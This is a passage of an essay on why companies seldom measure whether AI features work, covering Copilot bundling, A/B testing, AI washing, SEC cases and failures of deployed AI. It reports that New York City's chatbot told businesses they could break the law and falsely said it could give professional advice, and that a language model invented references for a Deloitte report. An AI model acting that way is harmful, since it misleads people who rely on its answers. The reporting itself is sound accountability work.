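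Helm writes that financial data for the 2025 holiday season confirmed that AI features had not increased sales of Windows on new PCs. But sales are a poor test of whether a single feature, such as the AI button in Notepad, works. They also depend on prices and on how many people need a new computer. Microsoft had ended support for Windows 10 that October, which gave many people a reason to buy a new PC regardless of its AI features.

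Microsoft could have tested the buttons when it introduced them. For example, it could have withheld the Photos button from some users, compared how often people with and without it finished editing a picture, and checked how often those who had it used it a second time.

### What a bundle hides

When a company sells an AI feature separately, each sale shows that a customer expected the feature to be worth its price. The customer may be mistaken, but whether they renew a year later indicates whether they still think it is worth paying for. A company loses this evidence if it adds the feature to a product people already need and raises the price of the whole package.

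In Australia, a Microsoft 365 Personal subscription, which includes Word and Excel, cost A$109 a year before Microsoft added Copilot and A$159 afterwards. Suppose 1,000 subscribers would all pay A$159 rather than lose Word, but only 150 of them think Copilot is worth A$50. If Microsoft sold Copilot separately for A$50, it would earn an extra A$7,500 and learn that 15 percent of these subscribers wanted it. Bundling Copilot would bring in an extra A$50,000 if subscribers saw no alternative, but Microsoft would learn only that they still wanted Word.

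Default settings also make the evidence less clear, though to a lesser degree. If subscribers can choose a cheaper plan without AI but stay on the more expensive one unless they act, some will stay because they never read the email. A company could find out how many by varying the default at random. If 80 percent of subscribers keep the AI plan when it is the default, but only 20 percent choose it when it isn't, most of the 80 percent were following the default. When AI is bundled, the company can still see whether subscribers open the feature and come back to it. But if the feature has a button in every document, some of that use comes from curiosity or accidental clicks.

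Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, took Microsoft to the Federal Court over this price rise in October 2025. It alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million customers who had automatic renewal. Microsoft told them about Copilot and the higher price in two emails and a blog post, and explained that they could cancel. But they could also switch to a "Classic" plan, which kept their existing features at the old price, without Copilot. The ACCC says customers could find this plan only by starting to cancel. It also alleges that Microsoft deliberately concealed the plan to keep more people on the more expensive one.

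About a week after the case began, Microsoft emailed subscribers to express regret and offered refunds to eligible customers who switched to Classic. iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* quotes Microsoft as saying that "in hindsight, we could have been clearer". This statement isn't an admission that Microsoft broke the law, and the company is defending the case.

*Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (July 2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, sets out what Microsoft and the ACCC still dispute. Microsoft accepts that it raised the prices, that the ACCC quotes its emails accurately, and that neither the emails nor the blog post mentioned Classic. It denies that this was misleading, arguing that subscribers pay for software that keeps changing and that Classic was a temporary offer to retain people who were about to leave, not a standard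 option. It also points to a support article and another blog post, both from January 2025, that did mention Classic. Maddocks expects Microsoft to have difficulty with these arguments, because Australian courts look at the overall impression a message leaves on an ordinary reader. The court had made no finding by the time of the analysis, and it appears not to have given judgment by early December.

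The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation into the same change on July 27, 2026. On its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA describes only suspected infringements and promises an update by the end of the year. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the annual Personal plan in the UK costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without.

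Whoever wins in court, the renewals are weak evidence of demand for Copilot. If customers didn't know they could keep their old plan at the old price, we can learn almost nothing from their renewals about whether they wanted the new feature. Responses to the refund offer could be more informative, because it described both plans and let people choose, but anyone who ignored the email stayed on the Copilot plan by default.

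### How often new features improve anything

Software companies have known for years that they are bad at guessing which features will work. Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's work on online experiments, reported with colleagues in 2009 that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft had tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. In 2017 he and Stefan Thomke, a Harvard professor, wrote that about half of the rest made no difference and about half made things worse.

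Other records are less flattering still. In 2022, Kohavi, Alex Deng and Lukas Vermeer collected success rates from several companies and calculated how often an apparent success would be a false alarm:

| Where the tests ran | Success rate | Apparent successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% |

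The last column follows from the conventions that most tests use. Suppose 10 of 100 features help. A test with an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement finds 8 of them. About 2.5 percent of the other 90 look like improvements by chance, which adds about two more. The team therefore counts about ten successes, two of which are false. Repeating a test before believing a good result makes more sense the rarer real improvements are.

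These rates don't transfer directly to AI features. They come mostly from products that engineers had already spent years improving, and a new technology may offer easier gains. But the teams in these records were testing ideas they thought promising enough to build, whereas a team told to add AI to its product may not have one.

Testing is worthwhile even if AI features do as well as Microsoft's average. Suppose a company builds 30 of them, and ten raise customer satisfaction by a point, ten do nothing, and ten lower it by a point. If it ships all 30, the gains and losses cancel out, and it has 30 features to maintain. If it tests them and keeps only the ten that work, it gains ten points. A small company may have too few users to run these tests, but Microsoft has enough users and a long record of such experiments.

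The test also needs the right metric. Kohavi and colleagues described an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. An AI assistant could likewise look successful because its poor answers make people ask again.

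### The case for mandates

There is a serious argument for ordering people to use AI. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, called Amazon's reported tokenmaxxing unhealthy, but he also told Roytburg that people are "rigid in how they do things" and mostly won't try something new without an incentive. Even in the Department for Business and Trade's pilot, where most licence holders had volunteered, the majority didn't use Copilot on an average working day.

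People find good uses for a general-purpose tool largely by trying it, but the person who does the trying gets only part of the benefit. An employee might spend five hours working out how to check contracts with AI, using a method that will save that employee three hours a year. The employee won't recover the time in the first year, but if 40 colleagues copy the method, the company will save more than 120 hours a year. Employees left to themselves will therefore experiment less than the company would like.

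This changes the multitask example, where the flat salary did well because the employee spent two hours a week looking for good uses without any incentive. If the employee would otherwise never open the tool, the flat salary produces no value either, and a usage target might at least get them to start looking. Gergely, who sees few good reasons to reward token use, credits Shopify's dashboard with giving developers a push in 2025, when the tools were weaker and most people were only experimenting. A target may do more good in the first months, when many people haven't started, than a year later, when those who still fall short may have little use for the tool.

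But the argument supports rewarding discoveries rather than token use. A company could pay a bonus for each method that colleagues adopt and still use three months later. It could also tell people what the tool is for. *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 frontline employees, in which 42 percent said that regular use of AI saved them about eight hours a week. Such self-reported estimates tend to be too high. But 66 percent said they had little or no guidance on what to do with the time they saved, and a usage target doesn't provide any.

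Scott Wu, the chief executive in Rogelberg's title, calls the push for more AI use "directionally correct" but wants companies to rank engineers by output. His company sells an AI coding agent, so he benefits from heavy use as long as customers believe it is worth the money. Bosworth and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have endorsed the push more strongly. Huang said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Neither man has published a comparison that would support his endorsement. Rising token bills have since made some companies more cautious.

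A company could test whether its mandate works by introducing it to a random half of its teams six months before the rest. It would need an outcome metric that employees can't raise by padding their AI usage, such as the number of customer problems that stay solved. If the teams with the target improve on that metric by enough to cover the cost of the tokens, the mandate is worth keeping. If only their usage is higher, the mandate has produced padding, or at best practice that hasn't improved results yet.

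The company could then drop the target and keep tracking usage. People who had found good uses would keep using the tool because it saves them trouble, while those who used it only to meet the target would stop within days. The same check works for a feature that a product team was ordered to add. After three months, the company could switch the feature off for a random group of users, give them an obvious way to turn it back on, and count how many do.

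## Why leaders gain little from measuring

A large company can test fairly cheaply whether an AI feature helps, for instance by switching it off for a random group of users. Leaders who don't order such a test may not expect to gain much from the answer. Sociologists and economists have suggested several reasons, most of them decades before generative AI. Leaders may care more about how the company looks, their own careers or the share price than about what the tool achieves, or the test may not be worth its cost.

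### Adopting AI to look modern

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations often adopt a practice because people expect any proper organization to have it. Their examples include personnel departments, research units and expensive hospital equipment. Adopting these practices gives an organization legitimacy, meaning that people believe it is sound and up to date. Legitimacy makes it easier to get loans, donations and investment, whether or not the practices work.

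Checking the results can put the benefits at risk. Meyer and Rowan wrote that in an organization that depends on legitimacy, close inspection "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". They therefore expected such organizations to keep the department or the technology but stop asking what it achieves, which they called decoupling. They wrote that hospitals, for example, try to ignore information about cure rates. Nobody has to plan this, because people inside and outside the organization can preserve their confidence just by not looking closely.

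If AI has become one of these practices, companies are likely to announce it eagerly but be slow to check its results. The gap between announcing and checking is likely to be widest where results are hard to judge. For example, a company would be less likely to evaluate an assistant that drafts strategy papers than one that issues refunds.

Some recent figures fit this account. *The AI era has a message for every CEO* (Nolan, 2026) cites an IBM survey of 2,300 companies in which 26 percent had a chief AI officer, up from 11 percent in 2022. Goldman Sachs reviewed earnings calls, in which executives brief investors each quarter. In the calls about the last quarter of 2025, 70 percent of the large US companies in the S&P 500 discussed AI, according to Sherwood News. Only 10 percent quantified its effect in a specific use, and 1 percent its effect on earnings, Fortune (2026) reports. Two quarters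 later, the last two shares were 11 and 2 percent, according to *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings*.

A company that gives investors no number for AI's effect may still have one. It may want to keep the number from competitors, or the effect may be too small to mention. Many companies also group AI with other automation, so they can't easily separate its effect. The companies that did give numbers reported dramatic improvements, as one would expect if those that found small improvements kept quiet. A new chief AI officer may be there for show or may be the first person in the company to measure anything.

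### Copying other companies

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field become so alike. They pointed to pressure from governments and powerful customers, the influence of professionals who trained together, and imitation. When managers don't understand a technology well, or can't say exactly what they want from it, copying a company that seems successful saves them from working out what to do themselves. If DiMaggio and Powell are right, managers will copy more when they are less certain about AI.

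Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, sees something similar outside the technology industry. He told Nolan that executives often follow the advice of the tools' builders without checking that it suits their own company. This is one expert's impression and doesn't show how many executives do this.

Copying can also protect a manager's career. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who want to look like good judges may follow others even when their own information favors a different choice. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) set out the model and corrected part of it in a comment on that paper.

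Suppose half of all managers are good judges of AI projects. A good judge's first impression is right 80 percent of the time and a poor judge's only 50 percent, so an average manager's is right 65 percent of the time. Nobody knows who the good judges are, including the managers themselves. Everyone initially thinks a certain kind of project has a 60 percent chance of paying off. One manager gets a good impression and invests. A second manager, at another company, sees the investment but gets a bad impression. The two impressions cancel out, so she again thinks the chance is 60 percent.

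Suppose a leader is deciding whether to invest in a project that has a 60 percent chance of paying off. It would earn her company $1 million if it paid off and lose $2 million if it didn't, so the company should expect to lose $200,000 by investing. She invests anyway because she wants to look like a good judge, and investing has a 60 percent chance of looking right, compared with only 40 percent for refusing.

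The same reasoning applies to what she does afterwards, although the economists weren't writing about measurement. An employer who understands her position knows that she would have invested whatever her impression was. The employer therefore can't learn anything about her judgment from the result, so she has no career reason to measure it.

The model doesn't explain why a leader would turn down a decisive test beforehand. If she knew for certain the project would fail, she could reject it and look wise when the other company's project failed. Reputation therefore better explains why leaders override weak evidence, such as a small pilot, than why they avoid strong evidence.

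Scharfstein and Stein thought managers would herd only if good judges tended to make the same mistakes, so that a manager looked less bad for being wrong when others were wrong too. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that this tendency makes herding stronger but isn't usually necessary for it. They also distinguished this reputational herding from the kind in which investors copy others because earlier decisions contain real information. Adoption figures can't be used to tell the two apart, since companies follow one another in both cases. But managers who copy to learn should want to see other companies' measured results, while those protecting their reputations mainly need to know what the others did.

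Leaders may also have reasons to want measurement. In a Harris Poll survey cited by Nolan, 79 percent of US chief executives believed they could lose their jobs within two years if they didn't deliver measurable gains from AI. The survey measured this fear, not how often boards dismiss chief executives for that reason. But a chief executive who has this fear needs a number that shows a gain, and may not need to know whether the gain is real.

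### Sponsors who choose their own measures

An AI project usually has a sponsor, the manager who proposed it, won the budget and answers for it. The sponsor often also chooses how to measure its success. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students decided how to divide a company's research money. Those responsible for an earlier choice that had gone badly put more money into it than those who had inherited that choice from someone else.

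A sponsor can have good reason to avoid a test even if she believes in her project. Suppose she thinks it has a 60 percent chance of working, and that without a test everyone will assume it is fine. A good result would raise her standing by one point and a bad result would lower it by three. On average, the test would change her standing by

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points

She would want the test only if she would lose less than 1.5 points from a bad result. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave Nolan advice that would reduce that loss. He wants senior leaders to protect people who run experiments, and to celebrate well-run failures instead of quietly shelving them.

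When most projects go untested, a boss can infer very little about any one of them from a missing test. A missing test would be a bad sign if sponsors of good projects normally tested them.

The best-documented example of a flattering measure comes from Presto Automation, which sold restaurants an AI system, Presto Voice, for taking drive-through orders. According to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Presto reported that more than 95 percent of orders needed no intervention. But Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff, leaving out workers in places such as the Philippines and India. Those workers entered every order in the first version of Presto's own technology and about 70 percent in a later version, which Presto began piloting in June 2023.

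Some restaurants used units that ran on another company's technology, and Presto passed on that supplier's figures without checking them. Several senior executives raised concerns internally, and one complained in January 2023 that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Presto knew how much work people were doing, so this is a case of a misleading metric rather than missing measurement. The metric showed how often a restaurant's own staff had to step in, which an owner might reasonably want to know. But it didn't measure how well the AI worked, and an owner who thought it did would have had no reason to look further.

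### What investors reward

Leaders may also benefit when investors reward them for announcing an AI project before anyone knows the result. In 1988, the economist Jeremy Stein described the general problem that managers who worry about today's share price may neglect investments that take longer to pay off, because shareholders can't see those investments clearly.

*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) applied this idea to 721 listed US companies outside the technology industry, from 2016 to mid-2024. It compared "AI talk", the weight of AI terms in executives' prepared remarks on earnings calls, with "AI walk", the share of the company's jobs that involved AI, according to employees' résumés. It used a language model to keep only the talk about a company's own in-house AI work.

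Companies that talked more about AI also tended to employ more AI staff, partly because large, well-funded companies did both. But when a company increased its talk, its AI hiring didn't rise over the next two years. Before 2019, talk had predicted hiring.

In Li's later conference poster of the same title, an increase of one standard deviation in AI talk was associated with a 0.2 percent rise in the share price in the three days around the call. (The 2025 paper puts the rise at 0.25 basis points, about 80 times less, which looks like a unit error.) For a company worth $10 billion, 0.2 percent is $20 million. Within a year the gain had turned into a loss of 1.9 percent. AI hiring had no immediate effect on the share price, but an increase of one standard deviation in hiring was associated with a gain of 9.3 percent over 12 months.

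Two of Li's other results are relevant to why executives talk about AI. After ChatGPT came out, chief executives whose wealth depended most on the share price increased how much they talked about AI far more than those whose wealth depended on it least, with no matching increase in AI staff. Companies also talked more about AI on calls held within a week of selling new shares, and investors rewarded that talk roughly seven times as much as at other times.

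Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, report a similar pattern for Chinese companies between 2018 and mid-2025. Heavy AI rhetoric didn't predict investment, but it was associated with higher returns for three to six months and lower returns from six to twelve months. But their measure of rhetoric includes a score for how exaggerated a company's slides look, so it should predict real investment poorly almost by design. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, a conference paper, also reports short-term overvaluation after exaggerated talk, lasting about nine months.

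Investors reward empty talk, but they also seem to value substance in what executives say. In *Research in Commotion*, Soto measured how closely executives' remarks resembled leading AI research papers and found that closer resemblance went with an immediate rise in the company's market value relative to its assets.

The reward for mentioning AI may also have faded. Between the end of 2025 and March 10, 2026, the share prices of S&P 500 companies that cited AI on their latest earnings calls rose by an average of 1.5 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for the others, according to FactSet (2026), a financial data company. After the next round of calls, FactSet (2026) found that companies citing AI were ahead for the year on average, at 13.1 against 7.7 percent, but behind on the median, at 5.5 against 6.2 percent. A few very large gains probably raised the average. These simple comparisons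 don't adjust for industry or profits, so they can't contradict Li's results, but they make it hard to argue that any company could raise its share price in 2026 just by mentioning AI.

### When the claims are false

The SEC has brought several cases over false AI claims. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $225,000 and $175,000, according to *The First Real Test*, a review of the cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The SEC did not fine Presto, citing the company's finances and cooperation (Ropes & Gray, *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration*, 2025). Individuals have faced harsher consequences. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising technology company, pleaded guilty to criminal charges after claiming results for AI software that had analyzed no real data, and was sentenced to a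 year and a day in prison.

Another case concerns Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases by itself. In *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), the SEC accuses the app's founder of raising more than $42 million with false statements about its AI. According to the Justice Department, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and Saniger told employees to keep the rate secret. Quinn Emanuel says he allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed it. Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

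In all these cases the government objected to statements about what the technology was or could do. A retailer makes no such statement when it tells investors it is excited about AI, even if it has never measured its refund assistant. Measuring might even increase its legal risk, because an executive who has seen a bad result can't honestly keep making optimistic claims.

The SEC's staff gave leaders some reason to measure in June 2024, when they said they would consider whether companies had a reasonable basis for their claims about AI's prospects. In December 2025 an advisory committee recommended that companies report separately on how AI affects their internal operations, if the effect is material. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that neither is a binding rule. It also reports that the enforcement chief, David Woodcock, said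 in an October interview that the agency was reviewing AI companies' disclosures. Investors can sue too, but Quinn Emanuel counts only 16 AI-related class actions in 2025, up from seven in 2023.

### How far the evidence separates the explanations

Li's results on pay and share sales are the most useful for telling these explanations apart. Companies talk more about AI when their chief executives own more shares. The wish to raise the share price explains that pattern better than the wish to seem modern or copy rivals, which should depend little on how many shares the chief executive owns.

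But Li studied what companies announced and whom they hired, not whether they measured results. He also excluded talk about AI bought from other companies, though most deployers get their AI this way. None of these studies tested whether gains in share price lead companies to skip measurement, but the link is plausible, because if the share price rises on the announcement, a careful evaluation a year later adds little to the gain.

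The evidence for legitimacy and imitation is weaker. Both could explain why companies adopt AI at about the same time and publish few results, but another possible explanation is that AI is useful and companies keep their numbers private. Meyer and Rowan's theory implies that measurement is rarest where output is hardest to judge, which a researcher could check. If reputation matters more, managers with secure careers should be more willing to act differently from their peers.

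The argument about sponsors rests mostly on common sense and a few examples. A large company could test it fairly easily by assigning outside evaluators to a random half of its AI projects and checking whether the evaluators report fewer successes than the sponsors do.

Surveys in which managers admit that their AI plans are partly for show are weak evidence of why organizations don't measure whether AI works. The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit and the Blame* cites one by Resume.org, a company that offers résumé services. Of 1,000 US hiring managers, 59 percent said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because "it plays better with stakeholders" than financial trouble. A company that publishes such a survey benefits from a striking result, and respondents may have just agreed with a reason the survey offered. The question was also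 about explaining layoffs and hiring freezes, so the answers don't show why anyone adopted an AI tool or failed to test it.

### When skipping the test makes sense

A leader who cares only about results might still skip a test. If ten employees use a writing assistant that costs $20 a month per person, the company spends $2,400 a year and can cancel at any time. A careful trial could easily cost more. But canceling doesn't reverse the mistakes the tool has already made, and without a test the company may not notice the faults that would lead it to cancel.

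An early trial may also be worth more for what people learn than for what the tool produces. Fuller told Nolan that companies "just have to get comfortable" with spending more now to learn. AI tools change so fast that a careful evaluation may describe a product nobody uses any more, as happened with METR's trial of early 2025 coding tools. A company that waited for proof would also have less practice when better models arrived. But people need some record of what worked to learn from a trial. The same article describes the ideal chief executive as thinking more like a scientist than a general, which would include keeping results.

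Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson make the most developed argument for patience in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a technology like AI, a company also has to invest in training, data and new ways of working. Its accounts record the cost of this work but mostly not the value of what it creates. Measured productivity therefore looks too low at first and grows too fast later, so its graph is shaped like a J.

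Suppose 100 employees produce $10 million of output a year. In the first year, ten of them stop their normal work to clean up data and redesign how the company handles refunds. Output falls to $9 million with the same payroll, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. If the new data and routines are worth $1 million, the company has produced as much as before. Two years later, everyone is back at normal work and output is $11.5 million. Measured productivity has risen 28 percent from its low point. This exaggerates the improvement, because the data and routines contribute to the output but nobody counts them as an input.

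The effect can be large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that measured US productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 percent higher if official statistics had counted the hidden investments that went with computer hardware and software. That estimate is for earlier technology, and AI may follow a different path.

Nolan gives the popular version of the J-curve theory, in which productivity "dips before it soars". In the original theory, part of the dip appears only because the records are incomplete. The theory is therefore a reason not to judge an AI project by its first-year profit, but it isn't a reason to stop measuring. In that first year, a successful project and a wasteful one may produce identical accounts. A company can tell which it has by deciding in advance what should improve before profit does, and by when, and then measuring it. For refunds, that could be the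 share that need no rework. The theory also doesn't excuse errors such as wrongly refusing one refund in 20, because turning those customers away isn't an investment in later productivity.

If cost alone explained why companies don't measure, they would measure their expensive projects and skip the cheap ones. Gartner's survey found that low performers didn't know the return on many of their AI initiatives, but the published figure doesn't show how large those initiatives were, so it can't be used to test this.

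### What a test is worth, and to whom

Even an expensive project may not justify a test. Suppose a feature has a 60 percent chance of being worth $500,000 to a company and a 40 percent chance of costing it $100,000. A test that would show for certain whether the feature will succeed costs $80,000. If the feature fails, it also costs people outside the company $300,000, for example by wrongly refusing customers refunds.

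| | If it works (60%) | If it fails (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, without a test | $500,000 | −$100,000 | $260,000 |
| Company, with a test | $420,000 | −$80,000 | $220,000 |
| Everyone, without a test | $500,000 | −$400,000 | $140,000 |
| Everyone, with a test | $420,000 | −$80,000 | $220,000 |

Acting on the test result is worth $300,000 to the company before subtracting the cost of the test, which is $40,000 more than shipping the feature untested. The test costs $80,000, so the company skips it. When the effects on outsiders are included, the test raises the average result from $140,000 to $300,000. That $160,000 gain is twice the cost of the test, so the test is worth running.

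The company makes this decision without being careless or hiding anything, and it would make the same one under quite different odds. If only a third of features worked, as in Microsoft's older experiments, the test would be worth about $67,000 to the company, still less than it costs. With these gains and losses, the company would pay for the test only if the chance of failure were between 80 and 84 percent. Below that range, failure is too unlikely to be worth checking for, and above it, the company does better to drop the feature without a test.

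Two of the assumptions matter a great deal. One is that the test is perfect. If it caught only half of the bad features, it would be worth $80,000 to everyone combined, which only just covers its cost. An ordinary test is likely to miss rare misbehaviour, so it could be worth much less there, even if the possible harm is greater.

The other assumption is that the company would lose only $100,000 before it noticed the failure and withdrew the feature. If noticing took three times as long and the company lost $300,000, the test would be worth $120,000 to the company alone, and the company should pay for it. A company that doesn't monitor its features is likely to notice a failure late and lose more. Its leaders may therefore skip a test because they underestimate what a failure would cost.

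The company's decision also changes if it has to bear enough of the harm to outsiders, through compensation, fines or lost customers. With the original figures, the test pays for itself once the company bears more than $100,000 of the $300,000 in harm. But a customer who never learns that the assistant was wrong to refuse her refund won't claim compensation.

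## Who noticed when deployed AI failed

In the cases that have become public, sometimes the deployer's own staff noticed the failure, and sometimes a journalist, an academic, a police officer or the organization that the system had harmed did. Hospitals provide the best evidence, because they record what happens to their patients and some employ researchers who publish the results.

### A sepsis alarm at hundreds of hospitals

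Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic reported values of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Across their 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, the AUC was 0.63.

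Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. With the alarm set to go off at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the ones with sepsis. Only 843 of the flagged stays, or 12 percent, were real cases, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one. All but 183 of those 843 patients were already getting antibiotics in time, and those 183 were the ones an alarm could have helped most.

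Epic's figures and Michigan's differ mainly because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. It also dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognizing patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

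A deployer did discover the problem, about three years after the model's release. But Michigan Medicine is unusual among deployers in having researchers who could write their own definition of sepsis and apply it to tens of thousands of records. Its result also didn't establish how well the model worked elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which matches what Epic promised.

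Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases without knowing it. Even with the alarm set separately for each site, 74 to 87 percent of flagged patients, depending on the site, didn't have sepsis.

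According to Epic, in August 2025, four years after Michigan's result, 95 organizations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one. Some of those still using the old one may have checked it on their own patients and been satisfied. The study gives no figure for this, and it wasn't designed to show whether either version reduces deaths.

### How many hospitals check their models

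Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to study whether US hospitals check their predictive models, and published the results in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. About 65 percent of hospitals used such models. Of those, 61 percent had checked their models' accuracy on their own patients and 44 percent had checked for bias, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works. Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to check than those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* quotes the researchers' suggestion that hospitals may wrongly assume administrative tools are less risky.

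It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 39 percent had never checked any model. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a brief from the US health department, separate hospitals that checked all or most of their models from those that checked only some or a few:

| Check, using the hospital's own data | All or most models, 2023 | Some or few, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Some or few, 2024 |
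|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 17% | 71% | 11% |
| Bias | 44% | 29% | 57% | 17% |
| Monitoring after launch | not asked | not asked | 58% | 20% |

The 2023 figures for "all or most" are close to Nong's, so her percentages probably describe thorough checking. By 2024, more hospitals were checking most of their models, although the share that checked any had barely changed.

In 2024, 15 percent of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, 21 percent didn't know whether it had evaluated them for bias, and 18 percent didn't know whether it had monitored them. If these are shares of the same total as the figures in the table, only about 3 percent said their hospital had evaluated no models for accuracy. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the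 sepsis alarm, a nurse who suspects that it misses patients may have trouble finding out whom to tell.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analyzed the same 2024 survey but included hospitals whose models weren't connected to their patient records. Its figures are lower, with 66 percent of hospitals checking most or all models for accuracy and 53 percent monitoring them after launch. About 47 percent did all three kinds of check for most of their models, while 33 percent did none.

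Both analyses rely on hospitals' self-reports, and only about half of the hospitals responded. "Evaluated for accuracy" could mean a study like Michigan's or a quick look at a chart from the supplier. The figures also don't include how many hospitals found a fault or what they did about it.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32 percent a year earlier. The most common use, at 73 percent of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes. The study covers only adoption, so it has no newer figure for how many hospitals check these tools.

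Notes are also harder to check than a sepsis score. A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, but it usually keeps no independent record of what a patient said in the consulting room. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and found that output could be good on average yet still contain serious errors and need a lot of checking by staff. A hospital that tracks only the average could miss a drafted note that leaves out an allergy.

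### Answers that outsiders could look up

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023, as part of a digital overhaul called MyCity. The bot ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. In March 2024 the commissioner for small business services, Kevin Kim, told a panel that the bot had "garnered trust". He also said "That can't happen to government" about an Air Canada chatbot that had misled a customer about refunds.

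On March 29 the news site The Markup and its partner THE CITY reported that New York City's chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. It told them they could take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash, and told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The reporters had asked it questions that a business owner might ask and compared its answers with the law. The officials quoted in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) cited no error rate when they praised the bot before the report or defended it afterwards. The city may have tested it privately, but a lawyer checking its answers to 50 common questions would have found the same kind of mistake.

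It took five months to discover that New York City's AI chatbot was giving wrong answers, and another 22 to remove it. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the answers were "wrong in some areas", the Associated Press (2024) reported, but he kept the bot online and promised to fix it. The city added a warning not to treat its responses as professional advice, but when The Markup asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible" in NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

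The city improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the questions the bot would accept. But although the journalists' evidence had been public the whole time, the city shut the bot down only after a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, went looking for budget cuts. A member of his transition team had seen the reporting and suggested the bot as a possible saving, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The bot was offline by February 4, 2026.

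The consultancy Deloitte corrected its mistake much faster. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report it had commissioned from Deloitte, for about A$440,000, on the computer system that penalizes welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher who works on health and welfare law, noticed that the report credited a colleague of his with a book she had never written. He then found more invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and alerted the press. By early October Deloitte had corrected the report, disclosed there that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay part of its fee.

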